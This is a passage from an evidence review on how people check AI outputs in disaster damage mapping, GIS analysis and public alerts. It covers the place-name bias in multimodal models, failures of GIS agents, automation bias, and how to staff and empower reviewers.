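Making people more cautious can also cause harm, for example by leading to an unnecessary evacuation. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) found that uncertainty information made people more cautious, and that maps without it led to less predictable responses. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tracked the eye movements of 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand. Zones graded from low to high hazard could lead to more cautious decisions under pressure than separate hazard areas, but people could also pay limited attention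 to the map. Graded zones may therefore remove a false boundary but still leave readers with a general sense of alarm.

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but reviewers are often trained analysts. *Assessment of how uncertainty representation in flood maps can affect geographic-based decisions* found that the users with the most map experience chose the most conservative sites and took the longest, while students accepted more risk. A county should test its own reviewers before relying on results from students.

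Redesigning a familiar graphic may not stop people from misreading it. In March 2026, the National Hurricane Center unveiled new "cone of uncertainty" maps that also show how storms could affect inland areas (Yachnin, 2026). Florida State University reports in a news release that an updated graphic helped people identify the areas under a hurricane watch but did not change their perception of risk (FSU, 2026). People still mistook a wider cone for a bigger storm.

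### Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

Uncertainty displays show how much to doubt a label, while explanations are supposed to show why the model assigned it. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. For a proposed solar farm, the inputs might include sunlight, slope and distance to the grid.

Monash University's *GeoAI and Renewable Energy*, a project funded in 2024–2025, explored how to present such explanations to people who choose sites for renewable energy. The first study, in which 14 participants helped design an interface, identified model validation, displays of uncertainty and ways to establish trust as important. Yet the participants sketched only maps, with nothing to show how the algorithm worked.

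The team then built a prototype that put LIME and SHAP explanations inside a map. In a second study, 16 participants identified four directions for research: bias in spatial data, changes in supply and demand, the best configuration, and climate projections. A second prototype focused on bias. Four domain experts worked through it in interviews, which suggested that visual design influences trust in the AI's recommendations.

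The sketches may mean that people did not want algorithmic detail, or that they could not picture it on a map. Either way, a separate chart of SHAP values is unlikely to suit people who think about a site by looking at the map. The finding about trust is also a reason for caution, because a good design could increase trust in a bad recommendation. The project does not report whether its prototypes helped anyone notice bad recommendations.

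Other evidence in favour of explanations has the same gap. In *GeoExplainer* (2023), experts tried a tool that adds written explanations to maps of statistical models. They found the explanations satisfactory, and one said they guided his attention to relevant areas. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (2026) argues that explainability is essential for using GeoAI responsibly in disasters, but it does not measure what errors reviewers catch. The experiment by Rastogi and colleagues discussed earlier comes closer to measuring this, but it combined explanations with extra time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

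By contrast, *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* describes a test by Xing and Sieber, who applied standard explanation methods to a land-use model. They struggled to choose suitable reference data, which some methods need as a baseline. Gradient-based methods, which measure how small changes in the input would alter the output, offered limited insight. The explanations also handled geographic scale poorly, and the researchers could not map them adequately. These results fit Ben Green's broader doubts about explanations, mentioned earlier.

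The objections to explanations are somewhat stronger than the support for them, because user satisfaction is weak evidence that people check the results better. But the land-use test assessed how good the explanations were, not how well reviewers performed, so it does not show that explanations are useless. They could plausibly help reviewers find errors that leave a visible trace. If the pixels that most influenced a "destroyed" label lie on the lawn, the reviewer has a good reason to check the building's outline. If a land-use model calls a building "commercial" mainly because of the car park next to it, a planner might remember that the car park belongs to a block of flats.

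An explanation cannot reveal damage that is missing from the image, though, because it draws on the same pixels as the label. It may even persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong "undamaged" label by highlighting an intact roof. A language model's written answers can be just as convincing and need separate checks.

A buyer with a limited budget should therefore pay for dated source images, calibrated scores and some independent evidence from the ground before paying for an explanation tool. If a supplier offers such a tool, the buyer should ask how many more wrong labels reviewers found with it than without it, and how many correct labels they changed.

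## Checking assistants that interpret images and write in words

An emergency manager can show a multimodal language model a satellite image, ask in plain English whether any buildings are damaged, and get an answer in seconds. Building a conventional damage classifier takes labelled images and specialists, so the newer tools appeal to agencies. But these tools also make a kind of error that a classifier cannot.

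A classifier works from pixels alone, so it gives an image the same label whatever the place is called. A multimodal language model has also learned from vast amounts of text, including accounts of past disasters, and it uses this when it interprets an image. That can help, for example if the model has learned what roofs in a region normally look like, but it can also lead the model to report what it has learned about a place instead of what the image shows.

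### How a place name changes the answer

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, measured this effect using 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024. In each pair, the earlier image showed only intact buildings and the later one showed damage in the same area. The researchers asked 27 models, 14 with publicly available weights ("open-weight") and 13 proprietary, whether each image showed buildings that a disaster had damaged or destroyed.

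The image and the question stayed the same, and only the sentence before the question varied. It named the place in the image (such as the port of Beirut), the place of another disaster, or a control place without a well-known disaster (such as Marseille), or it was left out. It never mentioned a disaster.

The table shows the average rates over all 27 models. The last two columns apply them to an invented set of 1,000 images, 100 of which show damage.

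| Place in the request | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms among 900 intact images | Misses among 100 damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% | About 67 | About 32 |
| True place | 12.6% | 72.7% | About 113 | About 27 |
| Control place | 2.5% | 54.5% | About 23 | About 46 |

Naming the true place made the models more likely to report damage, whether or not there was any, but no better at telling damaged areas from intact ones. In the invented set, precision would fall from 51% to 39%. Naming a control place led to fewer false alarms but many more misses.

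If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the total harm is about 350 units with no name, 359 with the true name and 432 with a control name. With this weighting, damage that the model overlooks in a place with no famous disaster is a larger danger than the fabricated damage mentioned in the study's title.

The evidence for that danger is less direct, however. The researchers used false control names, attaching "Marseille" to images of other places, and did not report how often models miss damage in a little-known town under its own name. They also tested four disasters from 2025 and 2026, using only models that did not recognise them. Naming the place and date lowered false alarms from 5.9% to 3.6% in open-weight models but raised them from 1.4% to 3.5% in proprietary ones.

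Naming the true place raised the false-alarm rate in 24 of the 27 models, though the size of the change varied widely. The rate rose from 13.7% to 36.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 22.2% to 34.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but fell slightly for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 1.2% to 0.8%. Haiku found only 58.3% of the damage when the place was not named, less than most proprietary models, so a buyer should not choose a model by its false-alarm rate alone.

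Two routine practices make the effect larger. Adding the month and year of the disaster to the place name raised the false-alarm rate to 21.6%. Giving the model images from before and after the disaster, as is standard in rapid mapping, also increased the effect, although a comparison should make it easier to see that nothing has changed. On 137 post-disaster images of undamaged areas, the true place name raised false alarms by 5.6 percentage points when the model had only that image and by 16.9 points when it also had the earlier one.

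Several results suggest that the cause is text learned in training rather than a failure to detect what the image shows. When given a place name and date, the models reported damage in 9.2% of their responses to a plain grey image, compared with 0.8% without them. The effect was larger for disasters that the models had learned more about. In the internal workings of ten open-weight models, the researchers could recover information about damage in the image just as easily with the name as without it. When they blocked the models from using the place name and date while processing the question and answer, the extra false alarms disappeared. A sharper image alone would therefore not solve the problem.

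### From a wrong report to a wrong rescue

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to make simulated rescue decisions for sites from 21 disasters. In one task, a model had to send its only search-and-rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. One site had the name of the disaster's location and the other had a control name. The models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the disaster location's name than when it had the control name. The pattern appeared in 26 of the 27 models.

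In the other task, a model considered one site and chose to do nothing, monitor it, or send an inspection or rescue team. It sent a team to intact sites 7.8 percentage points more often under the disaster-linked name than under a control name. No human analyst took part in either task, so the results show what models recommend, not how often a real crew would go to the wrong street.

Leaving out the place name does not fully solve the problem, because a model may guess the location. The researchers showed the models 204 residential images from 34 countries, none with visible damage, and asked in separate requests where each image came from and whether it showed damage. For images from countries without a recent major war, open-weight models reported damage in 19.3% of cases when they placed the image in a conflict-affected country and 6.9% when they did not. They named Ukraine in 58% of these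 misplacements. This is a correlation, and dry landscapes were even more strongly associated with false reports. Still, a reviewer cannot assume that a request without a place name is neutral.

### What the safeguards cost

The study tested common safeguards on requests that gave both the place name and the date. Without a safeguard, such requests raised false alarms by 14.5 points. The table shows how much of that increase remained with each safeguard and how each affected the detection of real damage.

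| Safeguard | Increase in false alarms that remained (points) | Change in detection (points) | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use only visible evidence | 3.3 | −21.3 | All |
| The same, with an option to answer "unsure" | 3.8 | −20.0 | Nearly all |
| Make the model list visible damage first | 9.5 | −4.8 | Nearly all |
| Make the model criticise and revise its answer | 6.3 | −14.6 | Nearly all |
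| Ask five times and keep only unanimous answers | 13.0 | +0.3 | 82.7% |
| Withhold damage reports with stated confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 | −20.8 | 73.8% |
| Take a majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 | +3.7 | All |
| Withhold answers that change when the name and date are added | 0, by construction | +2.2 | 83.5% |
| Include an estimate from SKAI, a damage classifier | 8.2 | −3.6 | All |
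| Include an estimate from a classifier adapted from Microsoft's | 9.4 | −1.8 | All |
| Let the model run SKAI itself | 6.9 | −4.3 | All |
| Include the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 | +3.8 | All |

The starting point differed slightly for three rows because some models could not be included. It was 15.0 points for the "unsure" option, 13.1 for the five repeated answers and 16.2 for models that ran SKAI themselves.

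Telling the models to use only visible evidence removed most of the effect, but it mainly made them more reluctant to report any damage. In the invented set above, a loss of 21.3 points would mean missing about 21 more of the 100 damaged images. A supplier who demonstrated this safeguard only on intact buildings would make it look excellent, because those images contain no damage to miss.

Confidence scores and repeated answers are poor guides to whether an answer is correct, because the models made these mistakes consistently. Their median stated confidence was 85 out of 100 for false alarms caused by the name and date, and 90 for correct detections. A majority vote across models didn't help much either, since many made the same mistakes.

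The most surprising result is in the last row. When the researchers correctly told the models that a detection tool had found 0.0% of buildings damaged in intact images, the place name and date still raised false alarms by 6.6 points. The increase was 4.2 points when the researchers told the models to weigh the image and the tool's estimate together, and 9.0 when they told the models to use their own judgement. With either wording, a perfect classifier would not remove the problem if the language model gave the final answer.

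Extra training on satellite and aerial images did not reliably reduce the place-name effect. One specialised model, GeoChat, had an effect of 44.0 points, six times that of the model it was built on. Another, TEOChat, reduced the effect by 10.6 points, but its detection rate for real damage was 30.0 points lower.

### Checks for the reviewer

These results suggest several checks, but the researchers tested only parts of them, and always without a human reviewer.

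| Check | What the study tested | What is an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Run the request with and without the place name | Automatically withholding answers that change | That reviewers would judge the withheld cases correctly |
| Compare the answer with an independent classifier | Giving the classifier's estimate to the language model | That keeping the two apart and reviewing disagreements works better |
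| Show the reviewer the image before the answer | Nothing | That it helps reviewers resist a wrong answer |
| Log the whole prompt | Nothing | That it lets an auditor find errors caused by the wording |
| Give coordinates instead of a name | Their effect on false alarms, which was under 2 points | That they are a safe substitute; the effect on missed damage is unknown |

*Running the request twice* has the best support. This left 16.5% of cases unanswered, which the study counted as a drawback, but an agency with reviewers can have them check those cases. For 1,000 images, they would have 165 to check, which would take 55 minutes at 20 seconds each. Reviewers should look at changes in both directions, since a name that changes the answer from "damaged" to "intact" may hide a real case. The check misses any error that the model makes both with and without the name, including one based on its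 own guess about the location.

*Comparing the answer with a classifier* works best if neither system is given the other's output. If the language model reports damage in a well-known disaster zone and the classifier does not, a person should open the image, because either system may be wrong.

*Showing the image first* means that the reviewer records "damage visible", "no damage visible" or "cannot tell" before seeing the model's answer. People remember famous disasters, so the first screen should probably leave out the place name. Reviewing this way takes longer than approving a finished answer, so an agency may want to reserve it for cases where the answer would lead it to send a crew or withhold aid.

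The log should contain the exact request, including any instructions or location details that the software adds without showing the user. It should also contain the image, the model version, the full answer and the reviewer's first judgement. Without the exact wording of the request, an auditor could not tell whether someone had added "Beirut, August 2020" to a request about an intact street.

### When the assistant runs the analysis

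As well as describing images, some assistants write code or operate GIS software to answer questions such as "How many homes are within 500 metres of the flooded area?" The result may be a single number, and a reviewer who checks only whether it looks plausible can easily miss a faulty method.

Suppose the building data use latitude and longitude, so distances are in degrees. An assistant might convert 500 metres to 0.0045 degrees and draw a zone of that width around the flood. The width would be correct north to south, but at Boston's latitude 0.0045 degrees covers only about 370 metres east to west. The software would report no error, and the map would look normal while leaving out some homes within 500 metres of the flood.

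In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents on 349 tasks based on questions practitioners posted in an online forum. Each task had a known correct output, and the agents used a fixed set of 128 GIS functions. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully solved 32.7% of the tasks, although only 2.9% of its function calls returned an error. Many of the failed outputs were close to correct, but a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell how close.

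The researchers ran these tests in July 2026 and deliberately left out Claude Fable 5, the stronger model that wrote their reference solutions, so current assistants may well do better. The types of mistake are a more lasting guide for reviewers. Among 1,381 failed runs, 28.3% lacked a necessary step, 18.4% performed steps in the wrong order and 13.4% used the wrong tool. Only 7.8% had a wrong setting or formula within a step. One common ordering mistake was to calculate slopes from elevation data before changing the resolution instead of after.

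A reviewer should therefore read the list of steps before looking at the map. For the flood question, the list should show:

- which flood outline and building data the assistant used, and their dates;
- how it converted both layers to a coordinate system that measures in metres;
- whether a home counts if any part of it is in the zone, or only if its centre is;
- how it avoided counting a home twice when the home touches two flood areas.

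Software can do part of this checking. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) tested two language models on 7,079 map-analysis tasks in Greater Boston. The models' code ran in 90.9% and 94.7% of tasks but passed its geographic checks in only 47.6% and 57.7%. One script produced negative travel times to hospitals. Another was supposed to find footpaths that cross zones around water, but never compared the positions of the footpaths and the zones.

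The researchers then gave each model explicit rules for the task, such as "travel times cannot be negative", and sent failed code back for repair. The pass rates rose to 77.5% and 81.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same checks guided the repairs and scored the results. Scripts that pass can still contain errors that the checks cannot catch. Xiao and colleagues list several, including an ambiguous question, a hospital missing from the source data, and an implausible pattern on the map even though the script used the right operation. Looking for these errors is a job for a person who knows the area.

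An assistant can list the correct steps and still produce wrong results if the underlying software has a fault. *GISclaw* (2026), which describes an open-source agent for map analysis, reports such a case in the calculation of a vegetation index. A function for loading images returned the data in an unexpected format, so the agent read a row of pixels as a colour band and produced wrong values without an error message. The language model spent 35 rounds looking for the cause without finding it, but needed only three to finish the task after the developers fixed the function. Calculating the index for one or two locations by hand, or with a separate program, could reveal such a fault.

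*Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* warns that a language model can give quite different accounts of the same data depending on the scale or boundaries in the request. An analyst normally chooses and records these, but someone typing a question may not realise they have chosen any. The assistant should therefore state the scale and boundaries it used, so that a planning office can apply the boundary test described earlier.

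The same review discusses two proposed remedies: requiring the assistant to run a GIS function for every spatial claim, and having it refuse when the data are insufficient. It found no field test of either in an operational system. Pothuri and colleagues' agents had to use GIS functions and still failed most tasks, which is a reason for caution about the first remedy.

### Alerts and maps for the public

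Errors in public messages are harder to correct, since people may act on a message or share it before anyone notices. In early January 2026, a US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for part of Idaho. Mellen (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*, reported that the map showed towns that do not exist, including "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that the office had used AI to create the base map. It deleted the post the following Monday, the same day the Washington Post asked about it.

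The wind forecast was fairly mild, and nothing in Mellen's report suggests that it was wrong. The AI had drawn the background, which a forecaster checking wind speeds might not think to read. A similar image from the Rapid City office in November 2025 had misspelled place names and the Google Gemini logo, but the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

This error is easy to prevent. The office can draw the base map from its official GIS layers and avoid using image generators for anything that shows locations. If it does use a generated map, software can check every place name and position against an official list before publication. Neither measure relies on a busy forecaster noticing a strange name.

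Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports a more serious case after Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. A county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's graphic of where a "sting jet", a band of very strong winds, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama who heard about it from a meteorologist, said the graphic was not meteorologically accurate. It did draw attention to the local risk, as the manager wanted, and a reviewer who asked only whether the message was clear and urgent would have approved it.

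Emergency managers often use jargon or leave out information that the public needs, as Bittle notes, so there are good reasons to want help with writing. *CrisiText*, by Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025), presents more than 400,000 warning messages for training models to do this work. The messages cover 13 types of crisis, and each has three deliberately weaker versions. An agency could use the weaker versions to test whether its reviewers notice a poor warning, although the researchers created them to study text generation.

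A fluently written warning can still be false, and an assistant's access to official alerts can matter more than its writing style. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested a Claude-based assistant on cases from real National Weather Service alerts. Without access to the alerts, the assistant wrongly suggested that conditions were calm in 26 of 69 cases (37.7%). Instructing it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not reduce these errors, which occurred in 31 of 69 cases, a difference that could be due to chance. With access to the alerts, the assistant made no such errors.

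Access to the alerts also led to false alarms, however. With a neutral prompt, the assistant raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases that had no alert. More detailed instructions reduced this to zero. The assistant also treated some of the weather service's test messages as real alerts. An agency therefore has to test an assistant on days without alerts as well as on dangerous days, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes the prompt.

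A program that searched for telltale phrases missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances that Fadurudeen had found by reading the replies. None of the replies stated outright that there was no alert; they only implied it. One person did all the labelling, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large difference between an assistant with alerts and one without.

For a real alert, a reviewer can compare the draft's hazard, area, start and end times, recommended action, and test status with the official record. The area also needs a separate check on a map. If a draft lists six towns, GIS software can show whether all six are inside the official warning area and whether the list omits any town inside it. A safer design has software copy these items directly from the official record, so that the language model writes only the sentences around them. When there are only seconds to warn people,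 the agency would need to approve the wording in advance. None of the studies here tested this arrangement, but it keeps the model from inventing a place or a time.

Bittle reports that most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts in the field believe its use is already widespread. If they are right, a ban gives staff a reason to hide how they wrote their drafts, which may then have no assigned reviewer and no log. An agency that allows AI drafts under a written checking procedure is more likely to find out which sentences the software wrote.

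## Choosing, training and empowering the people who check

A written checking procedure achieves little if the person who follows it is exhausted, poorly informed or afraid to disagree with the software. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power:* they can change the system or its effects.
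- *Epistemic access:* they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control:* they can decide what to do and carry it out, which severe tiredness or boredom can prevent.
- *Fitting intentions:* they want to reduce the risk, and no competing interest gets in the way.

The table translates each condition into a requirement for two kinds of office.

| Condition | Emergency operations centre | Planning office |
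|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer on duty can withhold a damage map without asking anyone first | No enforcement notice goes out until an officer has decided the case |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer sees the source image and can call someone who knows the local buildings | The officer has the permit history and can order a site visit |
| Self-control | Shifts have a maximum length, with breaks and a named replacement | Officers have time set aside for review, away from phones and visitors |
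| Fitting intentions | The reviewer is not the person who promised the map by 6 p.m. | Nobody's appraisal depends on the number of cases opened |

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only appear to give someone influence. A "reject" button is a pseudo-option if it sends the label to a queue that nobody reads before the crews leave. They argue that a person who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that denies its reviewers any one of these therefore cannot fairly blame them for errors that get through.

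The four conditions are based on argument rather than measurement, and they don't specify how much training or rest is enough. Experiments help somewhat with this, although they mostly tested people in other jobs.

### How often people accept wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

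In the easier trials, the picture showed everything needed to identify the aircraft. A statistical model predicted that when the AI's advice in these trials was wrong, cadets would switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The raw rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but the study cannot show this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. They correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public, which is about the same as guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores but not for the year of participation.

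The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is a poor measure of distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and kept it.

The task resembles map review because people compare an image with a suggested label in a few seconds. However, an aircraft picture with all its features visible contains enough information to find the right answer, while a satellite image of a flooded house may not. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have made these errors less likely. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate. The experiment also did not test whether people notice what the AI fails to report, such as missed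 damage. An emergency centre should therefore not use 8.3% or 18.2% as the expected error rate of its reviewers.

An experiment with medical experts is closer to an analyst's normal work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then received an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants rejected wrong predictions more often when they had longer to think, so the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

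Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three other studies did the same and found bias, but their evidence was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In image searches relevant to nuclear inspections, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found that novices were worse than experts at finding cooling towers. The novices also relied more on the model for the hardest images, where its help may well be least reliable.

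The design of the software also affects how well people check. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right answer as well as mark the error. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors, while sceptics changed more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The experiment had 2,784 participants, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

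A damage reviewer should be able to mark a label as wrong with one click and add the details later. The person who campaigned to buy the system should not be its only reviewer.

### What reviewers need from the job

Checking can also be unpleasant, which makes it harder to do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with twelve people who had graded student tests. The participants, in four groups of three, had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then designed a better interface for the task.

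Most of them started by grading every answer again themselves. They soon found this inefficient, and described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Their comments cover four aspects of the work that also matter for maps:

- *Autonomy.* Participants could check the answers however they liked, but they were unsure what they were responsible for, so the freedom did not help much. "Find wrong labels among these 500 buildings" is a clearer assignment than "check the map".
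- *Workload.* Some felt so responsible for every grade that they would have finished the checking in their free time. A manager should state which outputs nobody will check, so that reviewers do not try to cover them all.
- *Feedback.* Participants wanted to see their progress and the effect of their corrections. A damage reviewer could receive the results of ground inspections a few days later, including the errors they missed. A progress bar alone might only encourage speed.
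- *Skill.* Routine answers were tiring, while unusual and borderline ones were more engaging. One participant wanted to begin with the AI's least confident grades, "where they need me most". Others were drawn to the easiest or most enjoyable answers, so a manager should assign at least some of the cases.

One group separated finding errors from fixing them, because people who could change grades were tempted to regrade everything. This separation also fits the evidence from *Bias in the Loop*. A map reviewer could flag a suspect label and leave a colleague to choose the correct one, provided the colleague does so before anyone uses the map.

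Participants' comments in the workshops show what can make checking tolerable, which probably helps reviewers stay attentive. The workshops did not record how many errors people found, so they can't show how much it helps.

### Training on real failures

Training for map reviewers should include examples of the errors their particular system makes, because general lessons about AI are a poor substitute. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they see some in training.

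Training on *typical errors* should use examples from the system's own history. A damage reviewer needs to see building outlines that have shifted onto a lawn, coarse images in which a damaged roof looks intact, and areas the drone never covered. A planning officer needs to see extensions that the model misclassified as new houses, or a permit filed under an old address.

Knowing *local conditions* helps reviewers interpret what they see. They should know which houses were derelict before the storm, what temporary roof covers look like from above, and which fields flood every spring. Planners should know where people live in backyard dwellings that the land-use map has no class for. Someone from the area can teach this in an afternoon with old photographs.

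*Practice on known failures* lets trainees apply this knowledge to a decision. An instructor might show the reduced-resolution image of Dekle Beach with the model's labels, then ask whether the trainee would release the map. The exercise should also include maps that are good enough to release, because otherwise trainees could pass by rejecting everything. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such exercises routine, using "reliance drills" to test whether someone can recognise mistakes in an AI's advice. The paper does not show that the drills reduce errors. An organisation that plants errors in live work must remove them before anyone acts on the map.

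Reviewers can lose their skills when software does most of the work. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) lists complacency and loss of skill among the effects of poorly designed automation. To stay in practice, reviewers could label a small batch of images each month without the model.

Attendance is easy to record, but it does not show what people learned. The Florida team trained 91 disaster practitioners, for example, but a buyer would still need to know how many errors such practitioners find after training.

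### Staffing for nights and surges

Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and time pressure among the things that weaken oversight, but they set no limit on working hours. The figures here are simple arithmetic, and an organisation should test its own plan in an exercise.

Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A centre needs at least five to cover leave and illness, and twice as many if it wants a second opinion on difficult cases. Few counties can employ ten people for this, so most will need reviewers they can call in.

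Agencies have to arrange for extra reviewers before a storm. The county in the earlier example had six analysts and needed 23 to check 12,000 buildings in three hours. It could find the other 17 through agreements with neighbouring counties, a state agency or a university. These reviewers would need accounts, training on the county's system and a contact who knows the area. Reviewers in a distant time zone could cover the night shift during their own working day, and the storm is unlikely to have damaged their homes.

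The plan should cover what happens if there are still too few reviewers. The safer option is to check fewer buildings properly, mark the rest as unreviewed, and restrict what managers may use the unreviewed labels for. Spending less time on each building is the natural response, but it hides the shortage because every label still appears as "checked".

A planning office can also face a surge, for example when analysis of new aerial images flags 3,000 possible unpermitted buildings at once. If four officers can each review 15 cases a day, the work will take 50 working days. Since few of these cases are urgent, the office can release them in batches of 60 a day, rather than give the officers a backlog they can clear only by approving cases without reviewing them.

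### Authority to reject and stop

A reviewer on a night shift should not have to work out whether they are allowed to withhold a map. A short written rule can settle this in advance:

1. Any reviewer may reject a label, and the person on duty may withhold a whole map or stop the system, without prior approval.
2. Nobody suffers a penalty for stopping the system in good faith, even if the output turns out to be correct.
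3. When a map is withheld, staff switch to a named fallback, such as reading the photographs themselves.
4. A manager may overrule the reviewer, but must record their name and reasons.

The fallback matters because people rarely reject an output if doing so leaves them with nothing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Software left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and they had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues point out that this was probably because doing so could not save the drone.

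People who had only one action to choose from felt less responsible when the drone crashed than people with two or more. Those with one action also made better decisions, because in the first nine situations the simulated AI always left the correct action available. Real damage models are not that reliable, so a screen that offers only "approve" would remove the reviewer's judgement without the same gain in accuracy. Adding options beyond two made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. A screen with "accept", "wrong" and "cannot tell" may therefore be enough, provided each choice has a real effect.

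A planning office needs a similar rule for individual cases and for patterns. If an officer finds that the model has flagged a whole street because of an outdated permit file, they should be able to suspend every case on that street, including those assigned to colleagues.

### How approval becomes routine

Even a reviewer with written authority may stop using it if approving is always easier. Output targets, fatigue and fear of blame can each have this effect, and each is likely to show in the records.

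| Pressure | Why approval becomes easier | Possible signs in the records | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output targets | Every correction takes time that counts against the target | Very short reviews; fewer overrides near a deadline | The last cases were simpler |
| Fatigue | Looking closely takes more effort as the shift goes on | Overrides decline during a shift and recover after a break | The model did better on the areas checked later |
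| Liability | The reviewer has to justify an override but not an approval | Overrides fall after a new reporting rule; notes express doubt but the label stands | A model update reduced errors |

Output targets distorted reviews in the Robodebt scheme, and a minimum number of overrides would distort them too. It is better to set no individual targets and to base staffing on how long a careful check takes.

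Fatigue is easier to detect if software assigns cases in random order. Otherwise a reviewer might see the badly damaged streets in the morning and the intact ones in the afternoon, and would make fewer overrides later in the day even if still alert.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people may pay more attention if they expect to explain their decisions. But someone who must file a report after every override may let a wrong label stand because they doubt they can justify changing it. An organisation can make the burden of overriding and approving more even by asking for a one-line reason for each override, such as "outline off building", and for a random share of approvals.

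Logs should record when the reviewer opened a case, whether they opened the source image, what they decided and how long they had been on shift. Approving a case without opening the image is the clearest warning sign. But if managers use these logs to rate individuals, staff will learn to open the image without studying it. The logs can show where to investigate, but not whether reviewers miss errors.

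### When experts are too scarce

Qualified people are hardest to find during a disaster, when engineers are inspecting bridges and the only GIS specialist may be making maps for six agencies. Remote or volunteer reviewers could help, but their measured accuracy depends on what their labels are compared with.

Volunteers' work looks fairly good when experts judge it from images. GISCorps, a volunteer mapping organisation, compared experts' and public volunteers' ratings of damage from Hurricane Sandy. The two groups agreed on 63% of the 662 hardest images that had a majority rating in both groups, and one group saw no damage while the other saw severe damage in only 11%. For the satellite dataset *xBD* (2019), annotators labelled buildings and then reviewed the labels for consistency. Experts from organisations including NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency judged only 2–3%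 of a random sample to be wrong.

Checks on the ground were much less favourable. After Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, volunteers for the mapping project OpenStreetMap labelled damage from satellite images. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) compared their labels with a field survey of 1,340 buildings. Only 36% of the labels were correct. Of the buildings labelled "destroyed", 16% had been destroyed, and half of those labelled "undamaged" had major damage or worse.

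The volunteers were not the main cause. The researchers rechecked the images of a small sample of damaged buildings that had been labelled "undamaged", and most did look undamaged. IMPACT Initiatives also cites a study of the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, where an international network of scientists reached the same 36%. Experts would therefore not have done much better with the same images. The field survey had weaknesses too, since it began at least ten days after the volunteers' work and used a different damage scale.

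Volunteers seemed to exaggerate damage in Tacloban, the city that received the most media attention. In Carles, which they mapped only after the researchers asked, they did not overestimate any damage. News coverage may have influenced them, much as place names influence language models. But the volunteers in Carles had reviewed images from before the storm, which could also explain the difference.

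*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests how to organise such help. It analysed damage labels from 187 people, 179 of them school students. The students received about seven minutes of instruction, followed by 45 minutes of live feedback. One reviewer checked each image, and then a committee made the final decision.

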